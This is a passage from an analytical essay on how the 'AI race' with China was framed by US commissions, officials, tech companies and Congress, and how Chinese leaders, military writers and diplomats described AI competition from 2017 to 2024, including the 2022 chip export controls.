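Congress also created the National Security Commission on AI through the defense act for fiscal year 2019. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. Three of the five witnesses at Cruz's 2016 hearing became commissioners: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the computer scientist Andrew Moore and Steve Chien of NASA's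 Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Safra Catz of Oracle and Andrew Jassy of Amazon also served.

Schmidt campaigned for the commission's cause before it finished its work. Vanian (2020), in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*, reported that Schmidt warned China would lead the world in AI unless the United States spent billions of dollars more on research. "If we don't act now", he said, people would ask in 10 or 20 years how they could have missed it.

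The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence approved its *Final Report* on 1 March 2021. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) described its aim as "ensuring U.S. superiority in AI". In the report's executive summary, the word "competition" appears more than a dozen times. "Race" appears three times, all within two sentences, and one of the three refers to the space race, while "arms race" does not appear.

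The commission preferred the word "competition", but it still used the race frame, because it meant a competition that somebody would win. It described China as "determined to win this contest" and the American government as "not organizing or investing to win". It also wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China", a sentence The Washington Times quoted. The commission did reject the analogy Esper had drawn at its own conference sixteen months earlier: "The race for AI supremacy is not like the space race to the moon."

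To help the United States win, the commission recommended doubling non-defense spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also called for a White House technology council led by the vice president, easier immigration for skilled workers, and a second National Defense Education Act, named after the law that Congress passed in 1958 in response to Sputnik. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and to work with allies to control exports of chipmaking equipment. Nineteen months later, the US government adopted much wider export controls than the commission had proposed.

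The commissioners telling Congress that it had to spend more to win included executives of companies that might receive some of the money. The proposed national research infrastructure, for instance, would be built on "cloud computing resources", which Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle all sell. The proposals could still have merit, and university researchers had good reason to want more computing power.

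In the summary of its chapter on competition, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence acknowledged that the leading indexes of AI progress generally placed the United States ahead. It still argued for urgency because it judged that the gap was "closing quickly" and that China had a reasonable chance of overtaking the United States within a decade. The commission also warned that cutting research and business ties with China could hurt Americans, and recommended a regular, high-level dialogue between the two governments on AI and other technologies. It wanted the United States to affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

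These proposals had little influence on the report's reputation. Pascal and Hwang had already complained that similar suggestions in the commission's 2019 interim report "have gotten too little attention". The Nation's headline, *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, presented the final report as a call for a military race with China. The commission's leaders reinforced this impression. At a Pentagon press conference in April 2021, Work opened by warning that China posed a "severe threat" to America's technical predominance (Rev, *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

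### China as an argument against regulation

Esper and the commission used the prospect of losing to China to argue that the government should do more, while technology companies also used it to argue against regulation. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat", according to Transformer, and warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we’re going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

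A photographer also caught Zuckerberg's notes, which answered the question of whether to break up Facebook: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute places these notes near the start of a chronology of such arguments. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that people worried about the size of American technology companies, but China was not going to break up its own.

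The argument became more detailed in 2021, when the House of Representatives was considering several antitrust bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper on what it saw as the bills' national security problems. It argued that they would restrict mergers by American companies but not by foreign rivals, and could force American firms to share data with foreign entities. Twelve former security officials then made a similar case in a letter. According to the AI Now Institute, Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies. The South China Morning Post reported that when a related bill advanced in the Senate, Apple said the bill would give foreign competitors "a structural advantage", and the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank with technology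 industry funding, defended America's "national champions".

The signatories' ties are a reason to check their claims, but they do not show that the claims were false. A rule that binds Google and exempts a Chinese rival could help the rival, but that is weak support for the conclusion that America is safer with a few very large firms. President Biden rejected that reasoning in his July 2021 executive order on competition, which called for more competition at home as the answer to foreign monopolies. The AI Now Institute notes that the national security commission had itself called the concentration of the AI industry a threat to American competitiveness. China, meanwhile, was fining Alibaba and Tencent, which made it hard to argue that Beijing left its own large companies alone.

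AI Now presents this history as the growth of an "AI race" argument from "a sporadic talking point to an increasingly institutionalized position". The word "institutionalized" fits Eric Schmidt's commission. It closed in October 2021, and that month Schmidt and its former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, founded the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project with much the same goals. But many of the antitrust examples barely concern AI. Zuckerberg's note and Sandberg's remark were about the size of companies, and Apple's complaint, as quoted, was about "foreign competitors" in technology generally. These examples are part of a wider argument about competition with China, which companies could apply to AI as easily as to social networks or app stores.

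In September 2022, Jordan Crenshaw, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that a proposed federal privacy law could weaken American companies when the country was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI". His objection depended on the assumption that Chinese companies faced no comparable limits on their use of personal data. The AI Now Institute points out that China by then had a growing body of data protection law, while the United States still had no general federal privacy law.

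## How Chinese officials and scholars described AI competition, 2017 to 2022

The Chinese State Council plan that American officials cited as proof of a contest is long and mostly covers research topics, factories, hospitals, schools and courts. Only a few passages discuss competition between countries, and they do not name the United States or use the Chinese term for an arms race.

### The 2017 plan

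The main passage, near the start of *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a group of specialists in Chinese technology policy, begins "AI has become a new focus of international competition". According to the State Council, the major developed countries were treating AI as a way to become more competitive and to protect their national security. China's own situation had become "more complex", so it had to plan ahead and seize "the strategic initiative". The argument that China had to act because other countries were acting is enough to fit the race frame.

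In the State Council's Chinese text, the developed countries want 主导权, which is closer to "the dominant position", while China wants 主动, "the initiative". The State Council was accusing others of seeking dominance and claiming a more modest aim for China. The English translation obscures this difference by using "the initiative" for both.

The State Council's plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead the world in some technologies by 2025. By 2030 China was to reach "world-leading levels" overall, become "the world's primary AI innovation center" and occupy the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI technology. More than one country can be at a world-leading level, and the State Council may have meant only "a major center", because Chinese has no articles and 主要 can mean either "main" or "major". But "commanding heights" is a military metaphor for a position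 only one side can hold, and the plan's opening paragraph gives "first-mover advantage" as one of its purposes. Washington's reading of the plan as a bid for sole leadership was therefore fair, though not the only one possible.

The phrase "national security" appears at least eight times in the State Council's AI plan. One of the plan's six main tasks is "military-civilian integration", the sharing of research between civilian laboratories and the armed forces, and the State Council wanted AI to support command decisions, war games and weapons. The plan covers this task in a single paragraph but describes its economic goals in much more detail, with targets for the size of the AI industry in 2020, 2025 and 2030. The 2030 target is more than 1 trillion yuan.

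The State Council also admitted that China lacked major original results and that its gap with developed countries was "relatively large" (差距较大) in areas including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. DigiChina's translation mentions a gap but omits that it was relatively large in these fields.

The ambiguous phrase 人工智能竞赛 appears once in the plan, in a paragraph about popular science, where it means AI contests for the public. A keyword search for the phrase would return that paragraph but miss the passage about international competition, which uses 竞争.

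Some of the plan fits poorly with an arms race, in which governments don't usually invite their rivals to set up laboratories. The State Council encouraged foreign AI companies to open research centers in China and Chinese companies to work with leading foreign universities. It also promoted open-source software and joint work on international rules. But in the same section, it encouraged Chinese companies to buy foreign ones, which is a way of catching up.

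English-language media in China reported the country's competitive aims openly. Shine's *China eyes AI leadership globally*, a news report from Shanghai, quoted the State Council on the need to "create a new competitive edge" and mentioned international friction over military AI.

### Xi at the Politburo, October 2018

On 31 October 2018 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, held a study session on AI. Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University, gave a lecture, and then Xi Jinping spoke. The state news agency Xinhua published a long summary, which appears in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018).

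Xi called AI an "important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global science and technology competition. He wanted China to be in the front ranks of AI theory and to occupy "the high ground in critical and core technologies", a line that Esper quoted in Washington a year later. In the sentence about the initiative, which the state broadcaster CCTV repeated in 2025, the verb that DigiChina translates as "gain" is 赢得, literally "win". DigiChina's translation is reasonable because "win the initiative" is a stock phrase in Chinese, but an American official who wanted proof that China meant to win could have read the verb that way.

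Most of Xi's remarks concerned economic growth, followed by medicine, care for the elderly, city management and the need for laws and ethical rules. He did not mention the United States or weapons, at least in Xinhua's summary. AI was important to the leadership, but it was one of dozens of subjects the Politburo studied. Study sessions take place about every six weeks, according to CSET, and the next one on AI was not until April 2025.

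*Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (Cao, 2018), a report on the session in the English-language China Daily, leaves out the sentence about global competition. It replaces the "high ground" with a call for China to take the lead and command "cutting-edge technologies". The omission is weak evidence of censorship to soften the message for foreigners, because the article is short and also leaves out the remarks on the elderly, hospitals and ethics. DigiChina's editor also remarked that official media often gave much less detail in English.

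Xi himself did change his emphasis depending on his audience. Six weeks before the session, he wrote a letter to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which foreign officials, executives and scholars attended. According to China Daily's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018), he said that AI's opportunities and problems called for deeper international cooperation. Chinese media also published the letter in Chinese, so domestic readers could see both messages.

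That autumn, the scientist Tan Tieniu made the most detailed comparison with the United States, in a lecture to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Tan, deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called AI "the new high ground in strategic competition" (Tan 2018, in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). He predicted that this competition would become fiercer, and introduced the point by quoting Putin's remark about the leader in AI ruling the world, without naming him. He also told the legislators that the Trump administration wanted to use AI to preserve American military superiority.

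Tan's figures would have been less alarming in Washington, since most showed China behind. China had 1,040 AI companies and just over 50,000 AI professionals, while the United States had 2,039 companies and more than 850,000 professionals. China published the most AI papers but ranked 34th in the world by how often other researchers cited them, adjusted for field. Tan also cited an Oxford report that put China's AI capabilities at about half of America's. He described Chinese theoretical work as in the "follow-and-run" stage, probably a translation of 跟跑, "running behind". A search for 竞赛 would not find this racing metaphor.

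Tan's advice was nevertheless rather cautious. He warned of a bubble, complained that local governments and investors had "swarmed like bees" into AI, and asked for patience and more basic research.

### Military writing on "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military writers came closer to the arms race frame. They described modern warfare as moving through three stages: mechanization, "informatization" (the spread of computers and networks), and "intelligentization" (智能化), in which AI shapes weapons and command. In this scheme, a country can be behind at each stage.

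Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) argued in 2016 that AI was the most dangerous stage at which to fall behind. He said a country could buy new equipment to replace the old and build networks gradually, but with AI, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might come first.

This quotation comes from *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study of 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022. The researchers searched CNKI, China's largest academic database, for articles with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in the title. They read all 140 results, which total more than 800,000 Chinese characters, and used software to count words. Most of the articles' writers were military officers, defense engineers, policy analysts and academics.

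The United States appears in 90 of the 140 articles, or 64 percent. Its name is among the 20 most common words in the collection, excluding "AI", "intelligent" and "military", and comes up more often than those of all other countries combined. The writers also studied other countries, including Russia, Japan, Britain, Israel and India, and some thought China was behind Israel and Russia as well in using military AI.

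The Chinese writers in the collection treated the United States as both a rival and a teacher. The earliest article, from 1988, described an American computer system for military decisions and urged China to feel "some sense of urgency". There was little further interest until 2015. Interest then grew quickly after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy for preserving America's military advantage through new technology, and after the AI program AlphaGo beat a leading player of the board game Go in 2016. Hu co-wrote the most cited article in the collection, which is about AlphaGo's possible military uses.

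In 2017 Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote that the leading military powers, above all the United States, believed "the future arms race is an intelligent race". Wang argued that these powers were trying to widen their lead and that China "urgently needs to catch up". Wang presented the frame as an American belief and then proposed acting on it, the same kind of argument Esper made from the American side in remarks about the Gulf War.

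Wang's employer makes military electronics and stood to benefit from more spending on them, just as some of the American commissioners worked for companies that sold cloud computing. A few writers were more cautious. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforming the PLA on the basis of "a vague understanding of AI prospects" could do harm. The researchers found such caution rare, though people who write articles about military AI probably think more highly of it than other officers do.

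The Lancaster researchers conclude that Chinese writers wanted to catch up with the United States, while Americans worried about being overtaken. They do not report how many articles describe a race or a gap, so the conclusion rests on their reading of the texts. The figure of 90 articles does not provide that count, because an article can mention an American drone without discussing rivalry. The collection is also limited as evidence about the Chinese government. The researchers note that open journals do not represent the military's official position, but they later write of "Beijing's strategic anxiety" as though they had measured it from the articles.

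The contrast between catching up and overtaking may also partly reflect timing, since a country that is behind has to catch up before it can overtake. The State Council's targets for 2020 and 2030 followed this order.

### What China told the United Nations

In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines. China Daily described the paper as China's first proposal for regulating military AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used it to ask countries, "especially major countries", not to seek "absolute military advantage" and not to use AI to pursue hegemony. The ministry named no country, but Chinese diplomats usually use "hegemony" to refer to the United States.

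The ministry accepted that countries would develop "advanced weapon systems" and strengthen their legitimate defenses, but it asked them to keep weapons under human control, assess the risks and avoid using technologies too early. These requests apply to China as much as to the United States, but they are general, and the paper includes no way to check compliance.

The last paragraph concerns trade as much as weapons. The ministry opposed "drawing ideological lines or overstretching the notion of national security" and called for the removal of "man-made barriers" in science and technology. By then the United States had restricted sales of chips and other technology to Huawei and several other Chinese companies. Such restrictions would be harder to defend if other governments saw AI as a shared problem and not a race, so China had a practical reason to reject the arms race frame abroad, whatever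 its officials believed.

Seven months later, the People's Republic of China's (2022) working paper on autonomous weapons opened with the same sentence calling AI security "a common challenge for mankind". It then promoted the Global Security Initiative, a set of principles Xi had announced that spring.

### Battlefields and commanding heights

Xi had spoken very differently to China's leading scientists and engineers in May 2021, half a year before the Geneva paper. The newsletter Pekingnology published the Chinese text with an unofficial translation in *Xi Jinping's speech on science & tech on May 28, 2021* (Xi 2021). An official English version of part of the speech later appeared in *Strive for Greater Strength and Self-Reliance in Science and Technology* (Xi 2023). The two translations render the same passages quite differently.

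| Chinese | Unofficial translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 国际战略博弈的主要战场 | "the main battlefield of the international strategic game" | "one of the main fields of international strategic competition" |
| 围绕科技制高点的竞争空前激烈 | competition around the "commanding heights" is "unprecedentedly fierce" | "the contest in key sci-tech areas is fierce" |
| 坚决打赢关键核心技术攻坚战 | "resolutely win tough battles on key core technologies" | "make breakthroughs in core technologies in key fields" |
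| “卡脖子”技术 | "chokeneck" technology | "technological barriers" |

All four changes make the speech milder. The last also removes a grievance, because Chinese officials use 卡脖子, "to grab someone by the neck", for technologies that foreign countries can withhold. The official English still contains "competition" and "contest", so foreign readers could learn that Xi saw a rivalry, but not that he called it a battlefield.

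This is better evidence of softening than China Daily's short 2018 report, because the translation keeps the sentences and changes only their wording. The changes could still be stylistic, since Party language is full of military metaphors that sound odd in English, and a good translator might remove them without any political motive.

The same speech shows how routine these military metaphors are. Xi used 攻坚战, literally an assault on a fortified position, for the campaign against poverty as well as for core technologies. He also described China's response to Covid-19 as a successful war and asked scientists to serve the "main economic battlefield", meaning the economy. These metaphors treat problems rather than countries as the enemy. "Winning the battle for core technologies" may therefore mean only working very hard on chips, so it is weak evidence that Chinese leaders saw themselves in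 a race with the United States.

The term 制高点 ("commanding heights") also needs some care in translation. It can be translated as "high ground", but so can 高地, which in Chinese policy often means a hub. The State Council used 高地 in 2017 for clusters of AI companies in Chinese regions. Xi used the same word in a 2018 speech calling on China to become a "high ground for innovation". The party journal Qiushi first published the speech in 2021. A count of "high ground" in English translations would therefore mix references to a contest between powers with references to plans for industrial parks.

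The sentence about the "main battlefield" is harder to dismiss. In it, Xi said that countries were fighting over the commanding heights of science and technology, and he told his listeners to be on their guard. Later in the speech he listed AI first among nine fields in which China should aim for those heights. Although the speech was about science in general, it shows China's leader using the race frame in its broad sense, so the claim that China did not use the frame is wrong.

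The evidence better supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim that the frame's "stronger forms" come almost exclusively from the West. The State Council, Xi and the foreign ministry did not declare that China was in an AI arms race or that it had to beat the United States. Tan came closest among those speaking to an official audience, with his borrowed line about ruling the world. Several military writers went further, but they wrote in specialist journals, while American cabinet members and commissioners made such arguments in public speeches and reports.

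### Two comparisons of strategy papers

Published government strategies allow a more direct comparison between the two countries. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter based their term "geopolitical innovation race" on Chinese, American and European Union strategy papers. They also wrote the journal article *Arms race or innovation race?* (2025) with Daniel Lambach.

The term "innovation race" suits the State Council's plan well. The plan sets targets for industry as well as defense, gives companies a leading role, and encourages cooperation with foreign researchers. The term suits Hu's and Wang's articles less well, because they are about being beaten in a war. The choice of documents probably affects how well the term fits. A national AI strategy has to cover the economy, universities and public services, so it is likely to describe something closer to an innovation race than a military journal would.

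In *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) also used government documents and strategy papers from the same three powers. They reconstructed each power's story about AI, which covers how it sees the world and the technology, what it thinks the others want, and why it is competing. They found that the American and Chinese stories strengthen the expectation of an intensifying "AI race" for global leadership. The European Union appears more as a bystander, though it hopes to lead in setting international rules. Like Schmid and colleagues, they see the pursuit of status as a possible motive for the competition, and they find that the chances of cooperation vary from one aspect of AI to another.

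The two studies' conclusions are closer than their titles suggest, since both keep the word "race". The studies are not fully independent, because Lambach worked on both and had already questioned the term "AI arms race" in a 2022 article with Diehl.

The American and Chinese documents of these years differ most clearly in whether they name the opponent. The Pentagon and the national security commission named China, while the State Council wrote only of "developed countries" and the foreign ministry of "major countries". The American commission also feared that the United States would lose its lead, whereas the State Council planned for China to catch up.

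## What changed after the chip export controls of October 2022

Before 2022, Americans who described a contest with China mostly wanted the United States to do more, such as spend more on research or buy more AI for its armed forces. In autumn 2022, the Biden administration began citing the contest as a reason to hold China back.

### The controls and the official reasons for them

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in the US Department of Commerce that licenses sensitive exports, issued the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. Companies needed a license to send China the most powerful AI chips or computers containing them, and the bureau would refuse most applications. It also restricted equipment for making advanced chips and required Americans to get a license before helping certain Chinese factories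 make such chips. Some of the rules covered goods made outside the United States.

Earlier restrictions had mostly targeted particular companies, such as Huawei. In the Guancha.cn interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a Fudan University professor who studies American policy, says the first Trump administration mainly asked who might obtain a technology, while the Biden administration looked for the points in the supply chain that limit how capable Chinese AI can become.

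The Commerce Department gave military reasons for the controls. Its Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, and to speed up military decisions. The bureau cited an American intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, and it also objected to the use of AI for surveillance. No official in the bureau's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), mentions a race or winning.

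The rule and the press release word China's AI goal for 2030 differently. According to the rule, China intends to become "the world leader in AI". In the press release, Assistant Secretary Thea Rozman Kendler says it wants to be "a world leader". China's 2017 plan can be read either way.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

Three weeks before the controls, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had given a broader reason for them at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded when the national security commission on AI closed. He said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

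Schmidt's commission had asked in 2021 for a lead of at least two generations in advanced chips. A country can tell when it has reached that target, but a lead can always be larger. The lead also depends on both countries' progress, so slowing China down helps as much as speeding America up. Sullivan said the sanctions on Russia had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and had shown that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries.

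Sullivan described "a competitor that is determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership", which is the race frame in its broad sense, though he did not say "race" either. AI was only one of the computing technologies he listed, and he gave biotechnology and clean energy the same importance as computing. The Commerce Department described a Chinese military build-up that required an American response. Together, the two explanations come close to the arms race frame, but a search for "AI arms race" would probably miss both.

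Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo combined the military argument with the language of competition in December 2023. Her department had tightened the controls that October, again citing Chinese military modernization, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). "We're a couple of years ahead of China", Raimondo told a defense conference in California. "No way are we gonna let them catch up." Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* (2023) reported that she also called AI chips and similar technology, in the wrong hands, "as deadly as any weapon". The article paraphrased her as stressing that America could not "win the race" without its allies, but "race" was the reporter's word.

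*‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023) opens with Raimondo's request for more money for the export control bureau. Its budget had not grown in a decade and was about $200 million, which she compared to "the cost of a few fighter jets". Raimondo cited the contest with China to ask Congress for funds, as officials had in speeches from 2019 to 2021, but she wanted the money to keep technology from China.

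### "Must-win technologies" in the House

The full name of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party included the words "Strategic Competition". On 26 July 2023 the committee held a hearing on AI and other new technologies, *Commanding Heights* (2023). The title uses a phrase that Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, attributed to the Chinese Communist Party.

Krishnamoorthi told the audience to expect much talk of "must-win technologies". He argued that they were must-win because Xi Jinping thought so too, citing Xi's call to "win the battle for core technologies". Xi had used almost the same words about solving technical problems in his May 2021 speech to scientists, but Krishnamoorthi made the battle sound like one against the United States. Xi did see a rivalry between countries, but this quotation is weak evidence of it.

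The committee's Republican chairman, Mike Gallagher, said "We won the Cold War in part by controlling cutting-edge technology" and that America was now "all but giving it away". He compared the country to a homeowner who leaves the front door unlocked even though a burglar has promised to return. If the main danger is theft, more research is not enough, because China will get the results. Gallagher wanted stricter export controls, better security for research and limits on American investment in China.

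Krishnamoorthi also wanted to limit investment. He showed a chart on which 37 percent of the money raised by Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2022 came from deals with at least one American investor. That figure includes money from Chinese and other investors in those deals, so the American share was presumably smaller. He described the competition as one "between two distinct systems", in which the winner's values would be built into everyday technology. That made losing sound much worse than falling behind in a market. He also used the competition to argue for more immigration, since most of the world's best AI researchers worked in the United States.

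The witnesses mostly agreed with the two congressmen. William Evanina, a former head of American counterintelligence, called the Chinese Communist Party an "existential threat" and compared its actions to a slow terrorist attack. Josh Wolfe, whose venture capital firm manages $5 billion, wanted more public money for long-term science and no American money for Chinese military technology. He said investors like him were patriots who also wanted "great profits".

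Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, also wanted America to win, but was the most careful about how to do it. She warned that restricting a technology for which China already had an alternative could lose the United States sales and encourage China to leap ahead with a different design. As an example, she said China was already doing this with the laser sensors used in self-driving cars.

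Gallagher, a Republican, asked whether the government should restrict some technologies for all of China instead of restricting Chinese companies one by one, which he called "whack-a-mole". Raimondo, a Democrat, used the same phrase five months later to argue for the same change.

### "AI nationalism" in the Senate

Senators used China differently when the subject was regulation. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Three were about how to regulate AI in general, and the others covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach searched 15 hours of testimony for shared ideas about AI, marking relevant passages of one to six lines and grouping them into themes.

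Leach found three such ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and "AI nationalism". The last is the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. The investor Ian Hogarth coined the term in 2018 for the way AI increases tension between countries, and Leach extends it to claims that the technology embodies national ideals.

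In the clearest example, Rijul Gupta, the head of a company that detects deepfakes, warned senators against "the Chinese model approach", by which he meant heavy state regulation, and contrasted it with America's "market-driven approach". Zuckerberg had told the Senate in 2018 that regulation would let China get ahead. Gupta argued instead that it would make America more like China, a claim that can be made even if China is far behind.

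By 2023, people were using America's lead to argue both for and against chip restrictions. Sullivan had treated the lead as a matter of national security, and so as a reason to restrict chips. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, asked senators to balance national security against "preserving the U.S. lead". Presenting the two as competing aims suited Nvidia, which wanted to keep selling chips to China.

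Leach's category of AI nationalism is broader than the race frame. It includes OpenAI's Sam Altman asking senators not to burden small companies and researchers, in a passage that mentions no other country. The category also leaves out some talk of a contest. Senator Richard Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause in AI development because there was a "gold rush", in which the rivals would be companies, and Leach puts this under a different theme, the idea that nobody can stop AI. Leach does not report how often each theme came up, so the study cannot show how common AI nationalism was. It also has no hearings from before the export controls for comparison.

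Leach's central claim, that industry dominated the hearings, is also uncertain. Leach counts 10 industry representatives among 16 participants, or 63 percent, but elsewhere says that 21 people testified. If 10 of those 21 represented industry, its share was just under half.

The Senate's discussions of AI and defense were closer to those in the House. In remarks published by his office, Senator Chuck Schumer said that a forum on national security would address, among other topics, the risks if America's adversaries were to "get ahead on advanced AI".

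### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The most explicit call for a race came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The first of the 32 proposals in the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) was for Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Altman had reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched such a project.

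The commission proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which puts orders ahead of others. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, which was a secret government program, this one would pay private companies to do much of the work. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people at all cognitive tasks, then added that they would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is a far more ambitious goal.

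In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the USCC justified the urgency by arguing that whichever country leads in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor", especially when those technologies reward whoever gets there first. On that view, even a country that is ahead has reason to hurry. The commission judged that the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power, and that China was having "mixed success".

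The chapter's key findings include military uses of AI in China, such as unmanned vehicles, but they do not mention a Chinese program to build AGI or explain why building it first would give a country a lasting advantage. On the day the report came out, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, in the newsletter Obsolete, objected that the commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". Judging by the key findings, the criticism is fair. China might have kept a program secret, but the commission would still have needed some reason to believe one existed.

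Congress did not have to follow the commission's advice, and the commission could not start a project itself. But the proposal suited the politics of the moment. Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) linked it to "a broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China" at a time when neither Congress nor the new Trump administration planned much regulation.

### Containment and self-reliance in China

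Chinese leaders answered the controls mainly by talking about containment. In March 2023, according to the USCC, the State Council said that global competition and foreign "containment" required China to speed up its technological "self-reliance and self-improvement", another translation of 自立自强. That month, Xi told a meeting of political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were containing and suppressing China on every side. Naming the United States was a notable change from the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which had mentioned only "developed countries". But Xi was talking about China's development as a whole, not AI in particular.

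The language of containment presents China as a country harmed by American actions, while the language of a race presents both countries as doing the same thing. Containment suited the Chinese government, which opposed arms races at the United Nations while trying to catch up in chips at home. Xi had already called for self-reliance in his 2021 speech to scientists, and the controls gave him a better argument for it.

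The USCC rejected the Chinese term "containment", putting it in quotation marks and calling it "perceived". But it recommended something close to what the Chinese meant by the word. Its proposals included a task force to pursue "the goal of limiting China's access to and development of advanced technologies" that threaten American security.

China took the same complaint abroad in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced on 18 October 2023, one day after the United States tightened its controls. The timing was probably a coincidence, because governments take longer than a day to draft such documents. The initiative opposes exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI, as well as technological monopolies and one-sided measures that disrupt supply chains. It also asks all countries, especially major ones, to be careful with military AI. It does not name the United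 States. Much of it repeats the position paper that China submitted in Geneva in 2021, which also combined calls for military restraint with objections to trade barriers. Since that paper, the barriers had expanded to cover the main hardware for AI.

Chinese critics also used the Biden administration's own slogan against it. The administration described its policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies. In the Guancha.cn interview, Cai says the yard "kept expanding" as the administration added software, chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory. Cai was speaking in 2026, so the remark is weak evidence of what Chinese officials were saying before 2025. But the administration did add these items, which fits Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead better than it fits a policy of controlling only a few technologies.

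When the USCC proposed its Manhattan Project for AGI, the state-run China Daily attacked the whole report. *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024) began with the report's proposals on trade, industry and consumer products rather than with AGI. Its subheading cites experts as saying that the report makes Washington seem weak and "on the defensive". Although the article rejects the idea of a contest, this criticism suggests that China is winning one.

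### Separating the controls from ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the controls, so any change in 2023 could be a result of either. No one has published the yearly share of press articles using the race frame for 2022 or later, so whether the frame became more common is unknown.

Even a good count of articles using the arms race frame would be hard to interpret. ChatGPT led to many more articles about AI, many of them about homework or office work, so the frame's share could have fallen while the number of articles using it rose. The controls also created a new kind of story that mentions AI, China and competition together simply because it describes the policy.

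The order of events is better evidence of what people used the frame for. Sullivan's speech and the October rules came before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot have caused the decision to slow China down. It may well have changed what officials thought the contest was about. In October 2024 Sullivan spoke again about American technology, this time to officers at the National Defense University, where he presented a new presidential memorandum on AI and national security. AI had been one item on his list in 2022, but in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024) he said that "probably no other technology" would matter more to national security.

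Sullivan's warning had also changed. He said America's lead was "not guaranteed", and that a country with the best AI models could still lose if its rivals put theirs to use faster. But he did not want a race at any cost. He argued that safety rules would help the armed forces move faster, as safety standards had once let trains run faster, and he defended talks with China on the risks of AI, which the two governments had first held in Geneva that May. Some of the difference between the speeches must come from the occasion, since a speech launching an AI memorandum will be about AI.

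Critics disagree about when AGI became part of the reasoning. Transformer places the change after ChatGPT's release, when important members of the administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and that whoever built it first could gain lasting dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* places it earlier, tracing the controls to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the chips it needs. By this account, people who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI began in 2021 and 2022 to worry mainly about China, and former CSET staff brought the idea into the White House and the Commerce Department. CSET also produced the main counts of how often the American press used the race frame, though they predate the controls.

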